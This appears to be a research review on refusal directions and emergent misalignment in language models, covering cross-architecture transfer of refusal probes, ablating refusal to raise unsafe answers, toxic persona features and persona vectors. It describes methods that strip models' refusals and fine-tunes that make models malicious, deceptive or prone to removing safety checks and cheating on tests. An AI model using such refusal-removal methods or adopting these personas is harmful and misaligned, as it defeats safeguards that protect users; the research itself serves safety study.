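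Bosco and Srinivasan trained a linear probe on a transformer to detect harmful requests, then rotated it into each target model's activation space. On ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, the rotated probe reached an AUROC (the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one) of 1.00 in Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and Zamba2. This is an easy test, because the two sets of prompts also differ in style.

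A harder test used XSTest, a collection of unsafe requests and safe ones worded to resemble them. The team left out one of eight categories at a time, fitted the probe and the rotation on the other seven, and tested on the missing one. In Falcon-Mamba, the rotated probes averaged 0.95, the same as probes trained in Falcon-Mamba itself. On discrimination, the hardest category, the rotated probe scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99 across the eight categories.

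The control paired each source activation with the target's activation for a different prompt. With this control, the rotated probe's AUROC fell to 0.33 in Falcon-Mamba, below the chance level of 0.5. In the held-out test, the rotation fitted on matched pairs beat one fitted on mismatched pairs in all 16 cases.

The matching scores do not show that the map did more than find the target's own harm direction. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that it did, because a map that had found only this direction would not reflect which categories are hard for the target. But the rotated probe and the target's own probe both score the target's activations, so if the rotation had landed on the target's own harm direction, the two probes would be nearly identical and would do badly on the same categories.

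Another comparison is better evidence that the source model contributes something. The team used between 4 and 64 labelled prompts in the target model, Falcon-Mamba, either to fit a map from Llama or to estimate a direction directly. They tested both directions on a category of harm held out from both. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the direction carried over from Llama detected 74.2% of harmful prompts, and the directly estimated one detected 62.8%. The Llama direction was estimated from many more labels, and some of the information from those labels remained useful in Falcon-Mamba. The advantage disappeared on categories that the target's labels already covered.

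### Removing the carried direction

To test whether the carried direction controls refusal, Bosco and Srinivasan removed it from the target model while that model answered harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, judged the answers. As a control, they carried a random direction through the same map and made it perpendicular to the target's refusal direction. The table gives the share of unsafe answers.

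| Target | Source | Baseline | Carried direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6 | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba layers | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The effect in Falcon-Mamba is large and specific, and about the same as from removing the model's own refusal direction (41.5%). With ridge maps, transfer also worked from Falcon-Mamba to Llama. Removing the transferred direction raised Llama's unsafe answers from 2.5% to 79.0%, compared with 50.5% when Llama's own direction was removed.

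The evidence from RWKV-6 is much weaker because the random direction alone produced more than half of the increase in unsafe answers. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from disturbing the model. The gap between the carried and random directions also depends on how replies are scored. A keyword check gave 28.3% for the carried direction and 0.7% for the random one, because it counted replies as refusals if they opened with an apology, even when they then complied.

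In Zamba2's attention layers, the carried direction raised unsafe answers only from 8.9% to 16.7%, and its confidence interval overlaps with that of the random direction. The Mamba layers gave a much clearer result once the intervention was weakened. At the original strength, it broke the text, which led to mostly unsafe ratings for both directions. At the weaker setting, every reply stayed coherent, and 60.0% were rated unsafe with the carried direction, compared with 5.0% with the random one. Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that most of the refusal signal comes from the Mamba layers because there are many more of them, but they did not test this.

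Incoherent text is a wider problem for such measurements because Llama Guard tends to classify it as unsafe. When the team rotated Falcon-Mamba's direction into Mistral and removed it, the classifier rated 92.5% of answers unsafe, but only 3.0% of them were coherent. The team excluded that result.

Weng and colleagues found that MLPs contribute most of the difference in refusal in 18 transformers. Falcon-Mamba has neither MLPs nor attention heads, yet a direction carried over from a transformer controls its refusals. The models therefore cannot share a matching set of components. They could still perform the same sequence of steps with different parts, or share only a similar readout.

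### Where the direction is estimated and where it is applied

Researchers can estimate a refusal direction from a single layer's output, before the model adds it to the residual stream, or from the stream itself, which also contains earlier layers' outputs. They can also apply the direction at either place. Bosco and Srinivasan tested these two choices separately by steering models towards refusal on jailbreak prompts. Without steering, Falcon-Mamba and Mistral gave unsafe answers to 98% of these prompts.

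| Direction estimated in | Direction applied to | Falcon-Mamba, unsafe answers | Mistral, unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer output | Layer output | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| Layer output | Residual stream | 6.0% | 23.0% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100.0% | 48.0% |

The team kept the length of the added vector constant within each model. Where they applied the vector made no clear difference, since the intervals for Mistral overlap, but where they estimated it mattered a great deal. At this strength, the direction estimated in the residual stream made the models' text incoherent.

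Part of this result is arithmetic. If x is the stream and y the layer's output, then

x + (y + α r̂) = (x + y) + α r̂

so adding a vector just before the sum is the same operation as adding it just after. This would explain the identical figures for Falcon-Mamba, where each layer adds a single output. In Mistral an MLP comes between the attention output and the end of the layer, so the two interventions can differ.

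Refusal can be read from the residual stream as well as from the layer outputs. Arditi and colleagues estimated their directions in the residual stream and controlled refusal in thirteen transformers. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that refusal is the same representation in every architecture but that researchers must read it from the layer outputs. The second claim is too strong even by their own results. In a separate test with much weaker pushes, they found that a residual-stream direction lowered unsafe answers in Llama from 27.5% to 7.5% while the text stayed coherent. Directions from the layer outputs are more convenient because they seem to tolerate a wider range of strengths.

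A probe can also read information from a part of the model that does not use it. In Falcon-Mamba, a probe on the step size Δ separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.95, even when the prompts had similar wording. But replacing Δ with a constant barely changed the refusal rate, which was 95.8% with the replacement and 91.7% without it.

### Harm or refusal

Bosco and Srinivasan fitted their maps on harmful and harmless prompts, and this weakens the argument from rigidity. Suppose that, after centring, each harmful prompt produces the activation a in the source and b in the target, and each harmless one produces −a and −b. With n prompts, the matrix that determines the rotation is

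X_t X_sᵀ = n b aᵀ

and the best rotation turns the direction of a exactly onto the direction of b. It does so whatever the two vectors represent. For example, a = (1, 0) could encode a dangerous topic in the source, and b = (0, 1) the intention to refuse in the target. A quarter turn would match them perfectly, although the two models represent different things. A rotation cannot send every direction to the target's refusal direction, but it can always send one chosen direction there, and the fitting prompts determine which one.

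Real activations vary in many other ways that the rotation must also fit, and the result depends on the relative size of that variation. When the team fitted the rotation on raw activations, the carried direction had a cosine of 0.68 (from Llama) or 0.35 (from Mistral) with Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction, and removing it hardly changed the answers. When they rescaled every dimension to the same variance before fitting, the cosine rose to 0.998. This rescaling stretches some axes more than others, so the complete map is no longer a rigid rotation of the original activations.

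The carried direction and the target's own have a cosine of 0.998, so removing either one must have almost the same effect, and the effect of removing the target's own was already known. The removal test confirms that the map found the target's refusal direction, but it provides little further evidence about how that direction arises or whether it means the same thing in both models.

The mismatched control does not settle this either. Pairing prompts at random also pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones, which removes the contrast that would align a with b. A more informative control would shuffle prompts only within the harmful set and within the harmless set. If the probe still transferred, the map would need only the labels, not finer agreement between the models.

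A rotation preserves angles, so it can align several directions at once only if the angles between them match across models. The paper's data suggest that the angle between the refusal direction and the direction that a role-play jailbreak adds to a harmful request varies too much for this. The cosine between the two was between 0.52 and 0.74 in the residual streams of Llama and Mistral and close to zero at their attention outputs, but −0.30 in Falcon-Mamba and −0.49 in RWKV-6. Rescaling the dimensions could change the angles somewhat. Suppressing the role-play direction also had different effects in different models. It raised unsafe answers from 19.0% to 77.5% in RWKV-6 but lowered them slightly in Falcon-Mamba, from 81.5% to 79.5%.

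The models may therefore share a concept of harm, which is distinct from refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models encode the two separately. Codestral-Mamba, a state-space model for writing code, has had little safety training and rarely refuses. A probe trained on its activations detected harmful requests with an AUROC of 1.00, but steering the model along the corresponding direction did not make it refuse at any strength that left its text coherent. A harm probe could thus work in two models even if only one has learned to refuse, so its transfer cannot establish that they share a refusal computation.

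### Rebuilding the direction from shared concepts

Cristofano (2026), in *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs*, makes the broadest claim, that different models implement refusal through one universal circuit. The method fits no map between activations. It computes twenty concept directions in each model, such as mathematics, coding, negation and legal language, from 50 examples of each concept and 50 contrasting ones. It then writes the source's refusal direction as a weighted sum of the source's concept directions and applies the same weights in the target:

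r_s ≈ A_s w, r_t = A_t w

The columns of A_s and A_t are the concept directions of the two models, and w contains the twenty weights. If refusal is the same mixture of concepts in every model, r_t should work as a refusal direction in the target model.

Cristofano tested eight pairs of models. Four pairs connect Qwen3-VL and Ministral-3 models of different sizes, two stay within one of these families, and two carry the direction from Qwen3-VL-8B to GPT-OSS-20B and to the reasoning model GLM-4.6V. Removing the rebuilt direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98–99% to zero in the pairs within a family, and from 92–99% to 1–14% in the others. Scores on mathematics and coding tests hardly changed.

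The controls rule out some simple explanations, because they changed the refusal rate far less than the rebuilt direction did. For the pair from Qwen3-VL-8B to Ministral-3-3B, the rebuilt direction lowered the refusal rate by 81.0 percentage points, while a random one lowered it by only 2.1. Assigning the directions to the wrong layers lowered it by 5.6 points, and using the weights for the mathematics concept raised it by 1.2. In the three other pairs that Cristofano checked, random directions lowered it by only 0.8 to 3.2 points.

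However, the controls do not test the most important alternative, that the effect comes from concepts related to harm and refusal. The paper's list of concepts contradicts Cristofano's statement that the method uses no harmful prompts or refusal labels in the target. One concept contrasts harmful requests with harmless fact-checking, another compliant responses with refusals, and a third stock refusals with blunt demands. The target's concept directions therefore already include versions of its own harm and refusal directions, and weights that favour these concepts would pick them out. Cristofano reports that the refusal direction correlates strongly with the concepts for deceptive or malicious requests and for safety warnings. Repeating the test without the concepts related to harm and refusal would show whether the other concepts produce any of the effect.

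The procedure is also hard to interpret as written. Before the transfer, it subtracts the part of the source model's refusal direction that a set of concept directions can explain, and it then rebuilds the remainder from concept directions. The paper uses the same symbol for both sets of concept directions, but if they were the same, little would be left to rebuild.

The GPT-OSS result needs particular caution. Cristofano's paper reports that refusals fell from 94% to 8%, but Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction that reliably suppressed refusals in GPT-OSS without damaging its text. Cristofano's paper cites OpenAI's model but also describes it in a note as an anonymised internal research model, so the two results may come from different models.

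### Maps fitted without refusal data

The correspondence claim requires a map fitted without examples of the behaviour. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. They fitted their maps on prompts from LIMA, a small collection of general instructions covering factual questions, advice, planning and creative writing. They used harmful and harmless prompts only to estimate each model's refusal vector and choose its strength.

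The study covers all 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Earlier methods usually match each layer with one layer at a similar relative depth. The study's method matches each layer of one model with a weighted mix of all the other model's layers. It learns the weights, which can change from prompt to prompt, and then translates the mix with a small neural network. The learned matches mostly follow depth, but each layer is matched with a band of neighbouring layers, and restricting each layer to one counterpart made the match worse.

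The maps matched general content well. Sudakov and colleagues mapped activations for LIMA's held-out test prompts into the other model's space and looked for the nearest real activation to each. On average, that activation belonged to the same prompt 81 to 85% of the time, depending on the models' relative sizes.

Refusal transferred much less evenly. For each pair, the team used one model's refusal vector to suppress refusal in the other, at the strength that had worked best in the vector's own model. On AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 0.6% (Gemma-2-2B with the vector from Qwen2.5-3B) to 89.5% (Llama-3.2-1B with the vector from Llama-3.2-3B). The following shares are averages by model family.

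| Family of the steered model | Vector from Llama | Vector from Qwen | Vector from Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 80% | 18% | 68% |
| Qwen | 38% | 20% | 46% |
| Gemma | 9% | 4% | (one model only) |

Transfer can thus work even when the map between models is built without refusal data, but only in some pairs. It works best among the Llama models, which share a developer and much of their training. Gemma's vector also works well in Llama, so transfer is not limited to one family. But Llama's vectors hardly work in Gemma, and Qwen's vectors work poorly even in other Qwen models. If success depended only on whether two models' refusal directions correspond, transfer between them should work about equally well both ways.

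Some of the failures probably came from using the wrong steering strength. When the team chose the strength separately for each pair, unsafe answers from Llama-3.1-8B with the vector from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 16% to 73% on another set of harmful requests. This is a less strict test, because choosing the strength requires running harmful prompts on the steered model. In six of the 42 pairs, the best strength had the opposite sign, so pushing towards the source model's refusal direction suppressed refusal most in the steered model. All six used vectors from the two smaller Qwen models. Either the map reversed the direction in these pairs, or a large enough push in almost any direction disrupted refusal.

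A random direction carried through the same maps would help to distinguish these explanations, but the main comparisons are with other mapping methods, unsteered models and models steered by their own vectors. Llama Guard 3 again classified the answers, and it can mislabel broken text as unsafe.

Differences in how accurately the maps match activations also do not explain the unevenness. Sudakov and colleagues tried a simpler network that translates all layers at once without separating layers from features. It matched general activations much less accurately than their main method, yet on AdvBench with untuned strengths it produced 40% unsafe answers on average over the 42 pairs, compared with 36% for the main method. A transferred vector can apparently suppress refusal even when the map translates other activations poorly, which would be expected if a wide range of directions can stop the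 model from refusing.

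## Persona features that narrow fine-tunes strengthen

Refusal directions come from comparing two kinds of request within one model, whereas emergent misalignment lets researchers compare a model before and after a narrow fine-tune. In OpenAI's study of GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used this second comparison to find which features a narrow fine-tune strengthens. They propose that several of these features represent kinds of character that the model learned to imitate during pretraining. If they are right, different fine-tunes could make a model malicious by strengthening the same features, and the same could hold for different models that learned from similar text.

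### From 2.1 million features to ten

To get a range of misaligned models for the comparison, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously incorrect and subtly incorrect answers. They also used secure and insecure code as training data. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on any of the incorrect sets, but not on the correct ones. They measured misalignment as the share of malicious answers to 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Their grader was stricter than Betley and colleagues' and counted only answers that showed intent to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

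To describe what had changed inside the models, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using pretraining text. Its dictionary holds 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active on any one token. They then used this dictionary to describe the chat model before and after fine-tuning. For each feature i, they computed

Δᵢ = (mean activation after fine-tuning) − (mean activation before)

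on the 44 questions. They averaged this over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously incorrect advice and one on insecure code, and kept the 1,000 features with the largest increase. Next they steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at the same strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. Finally, they tuned the strength for each feature so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, and chose the ten features with the largest effect.

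Each feature's number is its rank by increase. The final ten include #10, #31 and #573 but none of the nine features that rose most, so a large increase does not mean that a feature controls misalignment. The ten steer well because the team selected them for that effect. The ranking step does not need questions that reveal the misalignment, since the four strongest features for steering still came between 45th and 73rd when the team ranked features by their increase on the fine-tuning data alone. The steering step does need such questions, and Wang and colleagues do not know how well a search without them would identify the features that control misbehaviour.

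### The toxic persona feature

Feature #10 controls misalignment most strongly. In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as wartime pilots joking about shelling mansions. In chat logs, it activates on jailbreaks (prompts that try to make a model ignore its rules), especially those that assign the model a rule-breaking character. Its peak activation was higher on such a prompt than on an ordinary instruction 96% of the time, and higher than on another kind of jailbreak 93% of the time. Wang and colleagues infer that the feature represents a simulated character rather than a single trait, and call it the toxic persona feature.

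Adding the feature's direction makes the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, for example by wishing for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppresses their misalignment.

The increase in this feature separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones across the advice and code datasets. However, several of these models had been used to find the feature, so this is not an independent test. The feature also became more active in GPT-4o models trained to cheat on coding tests, though less than in the broadly misaligned models. These models gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but they had become more deceptive and more likely to remove safety checks. Models trained briefly on human-written answers gave misaligned answers only once they also became incoherent, and the feature was not very active in them.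 Wang and colleagues think this is probably a different effect. The feature therefore seems to track one cause of harmful answers, and a monitor based on it alone would miss those with other causes.

The team mixed correct and incorrect examples in training sets of 6,000 to find out how much bad data it takes to misalign a model. Broad misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect answers for health advice and at 75% for code. The toxic persona feature had already risen substantially at 5%, or 300 examples, when the misalignment score was still zero. An average activation can register a shift too small to change any answer, so the feature could be expected to move first. Narrower behaviour may also have changed early, since on a broader set of tests, code vulnerabilities rose above their normal level before broad misalignment did.

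Another experiment suggests why training strengthens the feature. Fine-tuning lowers the loss, which falls as the model assigns higher probability to the training answers. Steering the original GPT-4o along the toxic persona direction, without any training, lowered the loss on every incorrect-advice dataset and raised it on almost every correct-advice one. Training on bad advice can therefore lower the loss by strengthening this feature. Many other changes would also lower it, so the experiment does not show that this is the main change training makes.

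The misalignment is easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of it. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, but the toxic persona feature stayed above its original level. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Training in an unrelated field apparently suppresses the broad misbehaviour without fully undoing the narrow fine-tune.

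### Different data, different features

One of the ten features is the toxic persona, and six relate to sarcasm or mockery, including sarcastic bad advice, satire, sarcastic remarks by fictional characters and scathing reviews. The other three concern fiction and first-person narrative. The ten features' directions are more alike than those of random features, but steering with them can have different effects. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature led it to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, whereas steering with the satire feature did produce factual errors.

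Each training set strengthened its own combination of features and produced its own pattern of bad behaviour.

| Training data | Features | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously incorrect advice | Satire and sarcasm in fiction rise most | More satirical or absurd answers |
| Subtly incorrect advice | Understatement rises more | Fewer absurd answers and fewer illegal recommendations |
| Insecure code | The most distinct combination | Less misaligned in every category and fewer factual errors, but more talk of control and privacy violations |

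No fine-tuned model's pattern matched the effect of any single feature. The feature for sarcasm in fiction produces absurd answers most readily when steered, and it was also more active in the models that gave more absurd answers. This link is based on one training run per dataset. Insecure code may stand out because the team generated its examples differently from the advice examples, not because they are code.

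The toxic persona feature increases in all the misaligned models, but that increase does not determine which harmful things each one does. The search ranked features by their average increase over nine models, which favours features that all nine share, so it could easily miss features specific to one dataset.

### Misalignment without refusal training

Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tunes on a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every query after removing refusals of unsafe requests from its post-training data. Before the fine-tunes, its misalignment score was 7%, almost entirely from a few narrow behaviours such as recommending suicide to vulnerable users. After training on incorrect advice, it became broadly misaligned to about the same degree as the ordinary model did.

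Emergent misalignment therefore cannot consist of losing learned refusals. Betley and colleagues had also found that training a model to stop refusing does not make it broadly misaligned. Since each change can occur without the other, models that share a mechanism for refusal may not share one for misalignment. Refusal and misalignment may still interact inside a model, because prompts that assign a rule-breaking character activate the toxic persona feature and can also stop a model from refusing.

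Safety training made more difference under reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and a grader rewards some of them. When Wang and colleagues rewarded versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers, the version trained without safety data became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers.

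Even if fine-tuning on bad advice does not work by removing refusals, it may weaken other features. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 features that weakened most after such training. Many of the features that could realign the model relate to answering questions or giving advice. The feature with the largest drop is most active on instructional text and, in conversations, on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Restoring it reduced both misaligned and incoherent answers to below 1% in all the misaligned models.

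Several of the features that best restored alignment caused only limited misalignment when the researchers subtracted them from the original model. OpenAI therefore describes the assistant features as protective and the toxic features as active drivers of misalignment. A single misalignment direction, computed as a difference between two means, would combine the weakening of the assistant features with the strengthening of the toxic ones.

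### Persona vectors

Wang and colleagues started from misaligned models and interpreted the features they found. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead started from a written description of a trait and built a direction for it, which they call a persona vector. Lambert (2026) describes the procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given a description such as "excessive agreeableness and flattery", one language model writes pairs of instructions, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The target model answers questions under both, and the researchers average the residual stream over the words of each answer. The persona vector is the difference-in-means between answers with and without the trait, at the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Chen and colleagues built vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, among others. Adding a vector strengthens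 its trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The activation along the vector at the end of a prompt predicts how strongly the answer will show the trait.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that instructions, examples in the prompt and training data can all change activations along the same persona vectors. Researchers can use this to screen a dataset before training, by measuring how far each example's answer differs from the model's own answer along one of these vectors. Adding the vector during fine-tuning can prevent the unwanted change, because fitting the data no longer requires the model to shift in that direction.

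Finding an evil vector in many models would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the extraction procedure works for almost any character. Lambert describes a study by Lu and colleagues that extracted vectors for more than 275 characters, including teachers, chefs and tricksters. The vectors differed most in how closely each character resembled the default assistant. This fits OpenAI's finding that misaligned models lose assistant features as well as gain toxic ones.

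To find out when persona vectors form, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, 2026) extracted vectors for four traits from successive checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. Early checkpoints cannot follow instructions, so the team had them continue stories about a character called Alex who had the trait. A working evil vector appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model. Humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The team found a similar pattern in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data.

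The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones but still worked for steering, much as directions with that cosine did in the sycophancy experiment by Luo and colleagues. Successful transfer therefore does not mean the representation stayed the same. Still, Reblitz-Richardson found that the same model, OLMo-3, mostly acquires its refusal direction after pretraining, whereas it can already represent an evil character near the start of pretraining.

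### Similar features in four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested whether models other than GPT-4o have comparable features. They repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using publicly available sparse autoencoders. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or computer-security answers and compared it with a copy trained on good answers in the same field. The comparison excludes changes due only to the subject matter. The models trained on harmful answers gave misaligned answers between 17% and 35% of the time.

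The 200 features that strengthened most in each model mostly concerned things like conversation structure, with no obvious link to alignment. But in all four models, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play strengthened, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity weakened. The team picked about 30 promising features per model by hand and used them to steer the models trained on good answers, keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%.

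| Model | Features steered | Features that induced misalignment | Label of the strongest | Misaligned answers with it | After bad medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 20.7% |

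The 62% figure comes from one feature in one model. That feature responds to attempts to turn the assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" version of itself, much like the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. The strongest features in the other models have different labels. One strong Gemma 2 feature produces megalomaniac declarations, and another produces rhetoric about mobilising the masses.

As a control, the team steered with 50 features chosen at random from the same top 200. These produced at most 0.2% misaligned answers on average, compared with 2 to 5% for the hand-picked features. The effect is therefore specific to certain features, although most of the hand-picked ones also failed to produce misalignment. The reported control covers Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, but not the Gemma 3 model that produced the 62% rate.

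The features also match less closely across models than their labels suggest. Vetter and colleagues matched features by short English descriptions, mostly generated by language models, and gave priority to themes from earlier work. They did not fit a map between the models' activation spaces. Their results support the recipe claim for misalignment, since the same procedure finds features that steer each model, but do not establish that the features in one model correspond to those in another.

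The features that best induce misalignment when steered are not necessarily the ones through which fine-tuning causes it. How much a feature rose during fine-tuning did not predict how well it induced misalignment. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the feature that induced the most misalignment did not realign the fine-tuned models across the three fields. Subtracting a different feature, the megalomaniac one, lowered misalignment in Gemma 2 to about 1%, and restoring an assistant-role feature in Llama lowered it from 22.9% to 1.7%.

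### The web texts behind the features

Vetter and colleagues then looked for the kind of text the models might have learned these features from. Because the models' pretraining data are not public, they searched one million web documents from an open corpus and ranked them by how strongly they activated each of 23 features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and coercive control, and texts about getting around restrictions. Features for sarcasm responded to mockery on many subjects. Many of the documents were opinion posts, blogs or fan pages about fictional characters.

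This tracing is correlational, because a document that activates a feature may not have helped create it, and the models may never have been trained on these documents. To test whether such text can cause misalignment, the team paired the top documents with suitable user questions and fine-tuned three of the models on the pairs. The most misaligned of the three gave misaligned answers 4.6% of the time, and 32% of its answers were incoherent.

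The result changed when GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers using the same documents only as inspiration. After training on these pairs, Gemma 3 gave 10.4% misaligned answers, with incoherence below 10%. Gemma 2 reached 10.8% after training on pairs derived from a Gemma 3 feature, so the effect does not require text tailored to the model's own features. Pairs inspired by random documents produced less misalignment (4.0% in Gemma 3), which suggests that the villainous content matters as well as the format.

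Activating a persona feature with suitable text is therefore not enough. Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that fine-tuning ties a persona formed in pretraining to the assistant's role, and that synthetic data picks out this persona efficiently instead of adding new content. They leave open whether the question-and-answer format or some property of model-written text makes the difference. Human-written answers with the same content would help separate these two explanations.

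### The persona account as a hypothesis

The persona account is a natural explanation for these findings. Pretraining text comes from many kinds of people and characters, so a model that predicts it well learns to imitate them. A narrow fine-tune then makes the assistant more like whichever characters would have written the fine-tuning answers. Papers often use "persona" vaguely, but *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the traits, values and style that stay constant across one speaker's documents.

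Marks and colleagues at Anthropic call their version the persona selection model. It holds that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and that this character's traits largely determine how the system behaves. To predict the effect of training on an answer, one asks what sort of character would give it. In its most literal form, fine-tuning updates the odds between characters as evidence would:

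new odds of malicious to competent = old odds × P(answer | malicious) / P(answer | competent)

Suppose the odds that a programmer is malicious rather than competent start at 1 to 99, and that a malicious programmer would leave an unmentioned security hole in half of all answers, while a competent one would do so in 1%. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds by 50, so two raise them to about 25 to 1. If the user asks for insecure code, both programmers would provide it, so the odds stay the same. This would explain why most of the misalignment disappeared in Betley and colleagues' educational control, but not why Nadaf failed to reproduce that result in a Qwen model. Marks and colleagues consider the literal version of this account somewhat too strong.

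Several results support the general idea. Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, and the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were adopting a "bad boy" persona. The reward gave the models far less information than a set of written answers would have, which suggests that the training drew on something they already had. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on third-person stories about human characters can transfer the characters' traits to the assistant, even though the stories give no direct evidence about the assistant's character. Nadaf cites work by Su and colleagues in which training on data written in character produced stronger and more transferable misalignment than training on merely incorrect advice.

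However, the feature studies are biased towards this account. The dictionary for GPT-4o came from the base model, so the method can show that fine-tuning strengthened an existing feature but cannot reveal a direction that fine-tuning created. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that features reused from pretraining may simply be easier to interpret, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new persona will be. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning may also damage the model's general ability to keep characters apart. Some researchers deny that emergent misalignment is a change of persona.

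The persona account offers a possible shared mechanism for the recurring directions, in which fine-tuning on harmful answers strengthens a representation of a malicious character, and that representation changes behaviour in other contexts. The loss experiment and the steering results each support one of these steps in GPT-4o, but neither shows which model components produce these effects. The mechanism may also depend on how the model is trained. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a persona direction that controls misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B, but whether fine-tuning acted through it depended on the training method.

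## Whether different fine-tunes converge on one misalignment direction

If narrow fine-tuning makes a model malicious by strengthening a character it already represents, fine-tuning it on unrelated datasets should shift its activations in much the same direction. Soligo and colleagues reported this result in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). It became the main evidence for a general misalignment direction, but work from 2026 suggests that the result depends on how similar the training datasets are.

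### The convergence claim

Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one chat model on different kinds of harmful advice and computed a difference-in-means direction for each copy. According to Nadaf, the cosine similarity between two copies' directions was above 0.8 in all but four layers. In one copy, 17% of answers were misaligned. Removing that copy's layer-24 direction at every layer lowered the rate to 0.25%, and removing it only at layer 24 lowered the rate to 4%. Removing the same direction also reduced misalignment by 90% and 78% in copies trained on other data with other settings.

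This transfer is roughly what the cosines predict. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activation by a distance s along a copy's own direction m, and we remove another copy's direction v, which has a cosine of c with m. The shift that remains along m is

m · (s m − (v · s m) v) = s (1 − c²)

so a cosine of 0.8 takes away 64% of the shift, and a cosine of 0.9 takes away 81%. The transfer shows that the part the directions share affects behaviour, but it adds little to the evidence that they are alike.

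All the copies came from low-rank fine-tuning, which keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains only a small correction:

W′ = W + B A

B has r columns and A has r rows, so the correction can change the matrix's output along at most r directions. Common choices are r = 32 and r = 1. The copies that agree were therefore all made by restricted updates to the same starting model, and the restriction may make them more alike. Soligo and colleagues cautioned that one effective direction does not rule out a more complex representation. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, add that similar directions do not establish whether the copies use the same components.

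### Advice and code

Li and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that directions from different fine-tunes agree only when the kinds of training data are similar. They computed directions in the same way for fine-tunes of OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, and included data written as code. One dataset contains unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Nothing in it is harmful, but it can still cause emergent misalignment.

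They also rewrote the medical and aesthetic data as code without changing the content. For example, a question about favourite music became a request for a function that returns the assistant's favourite style, and the reply became a function that returns the sentence about recorder solos.

| Base model | Training data compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
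| OLMo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| OLMo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

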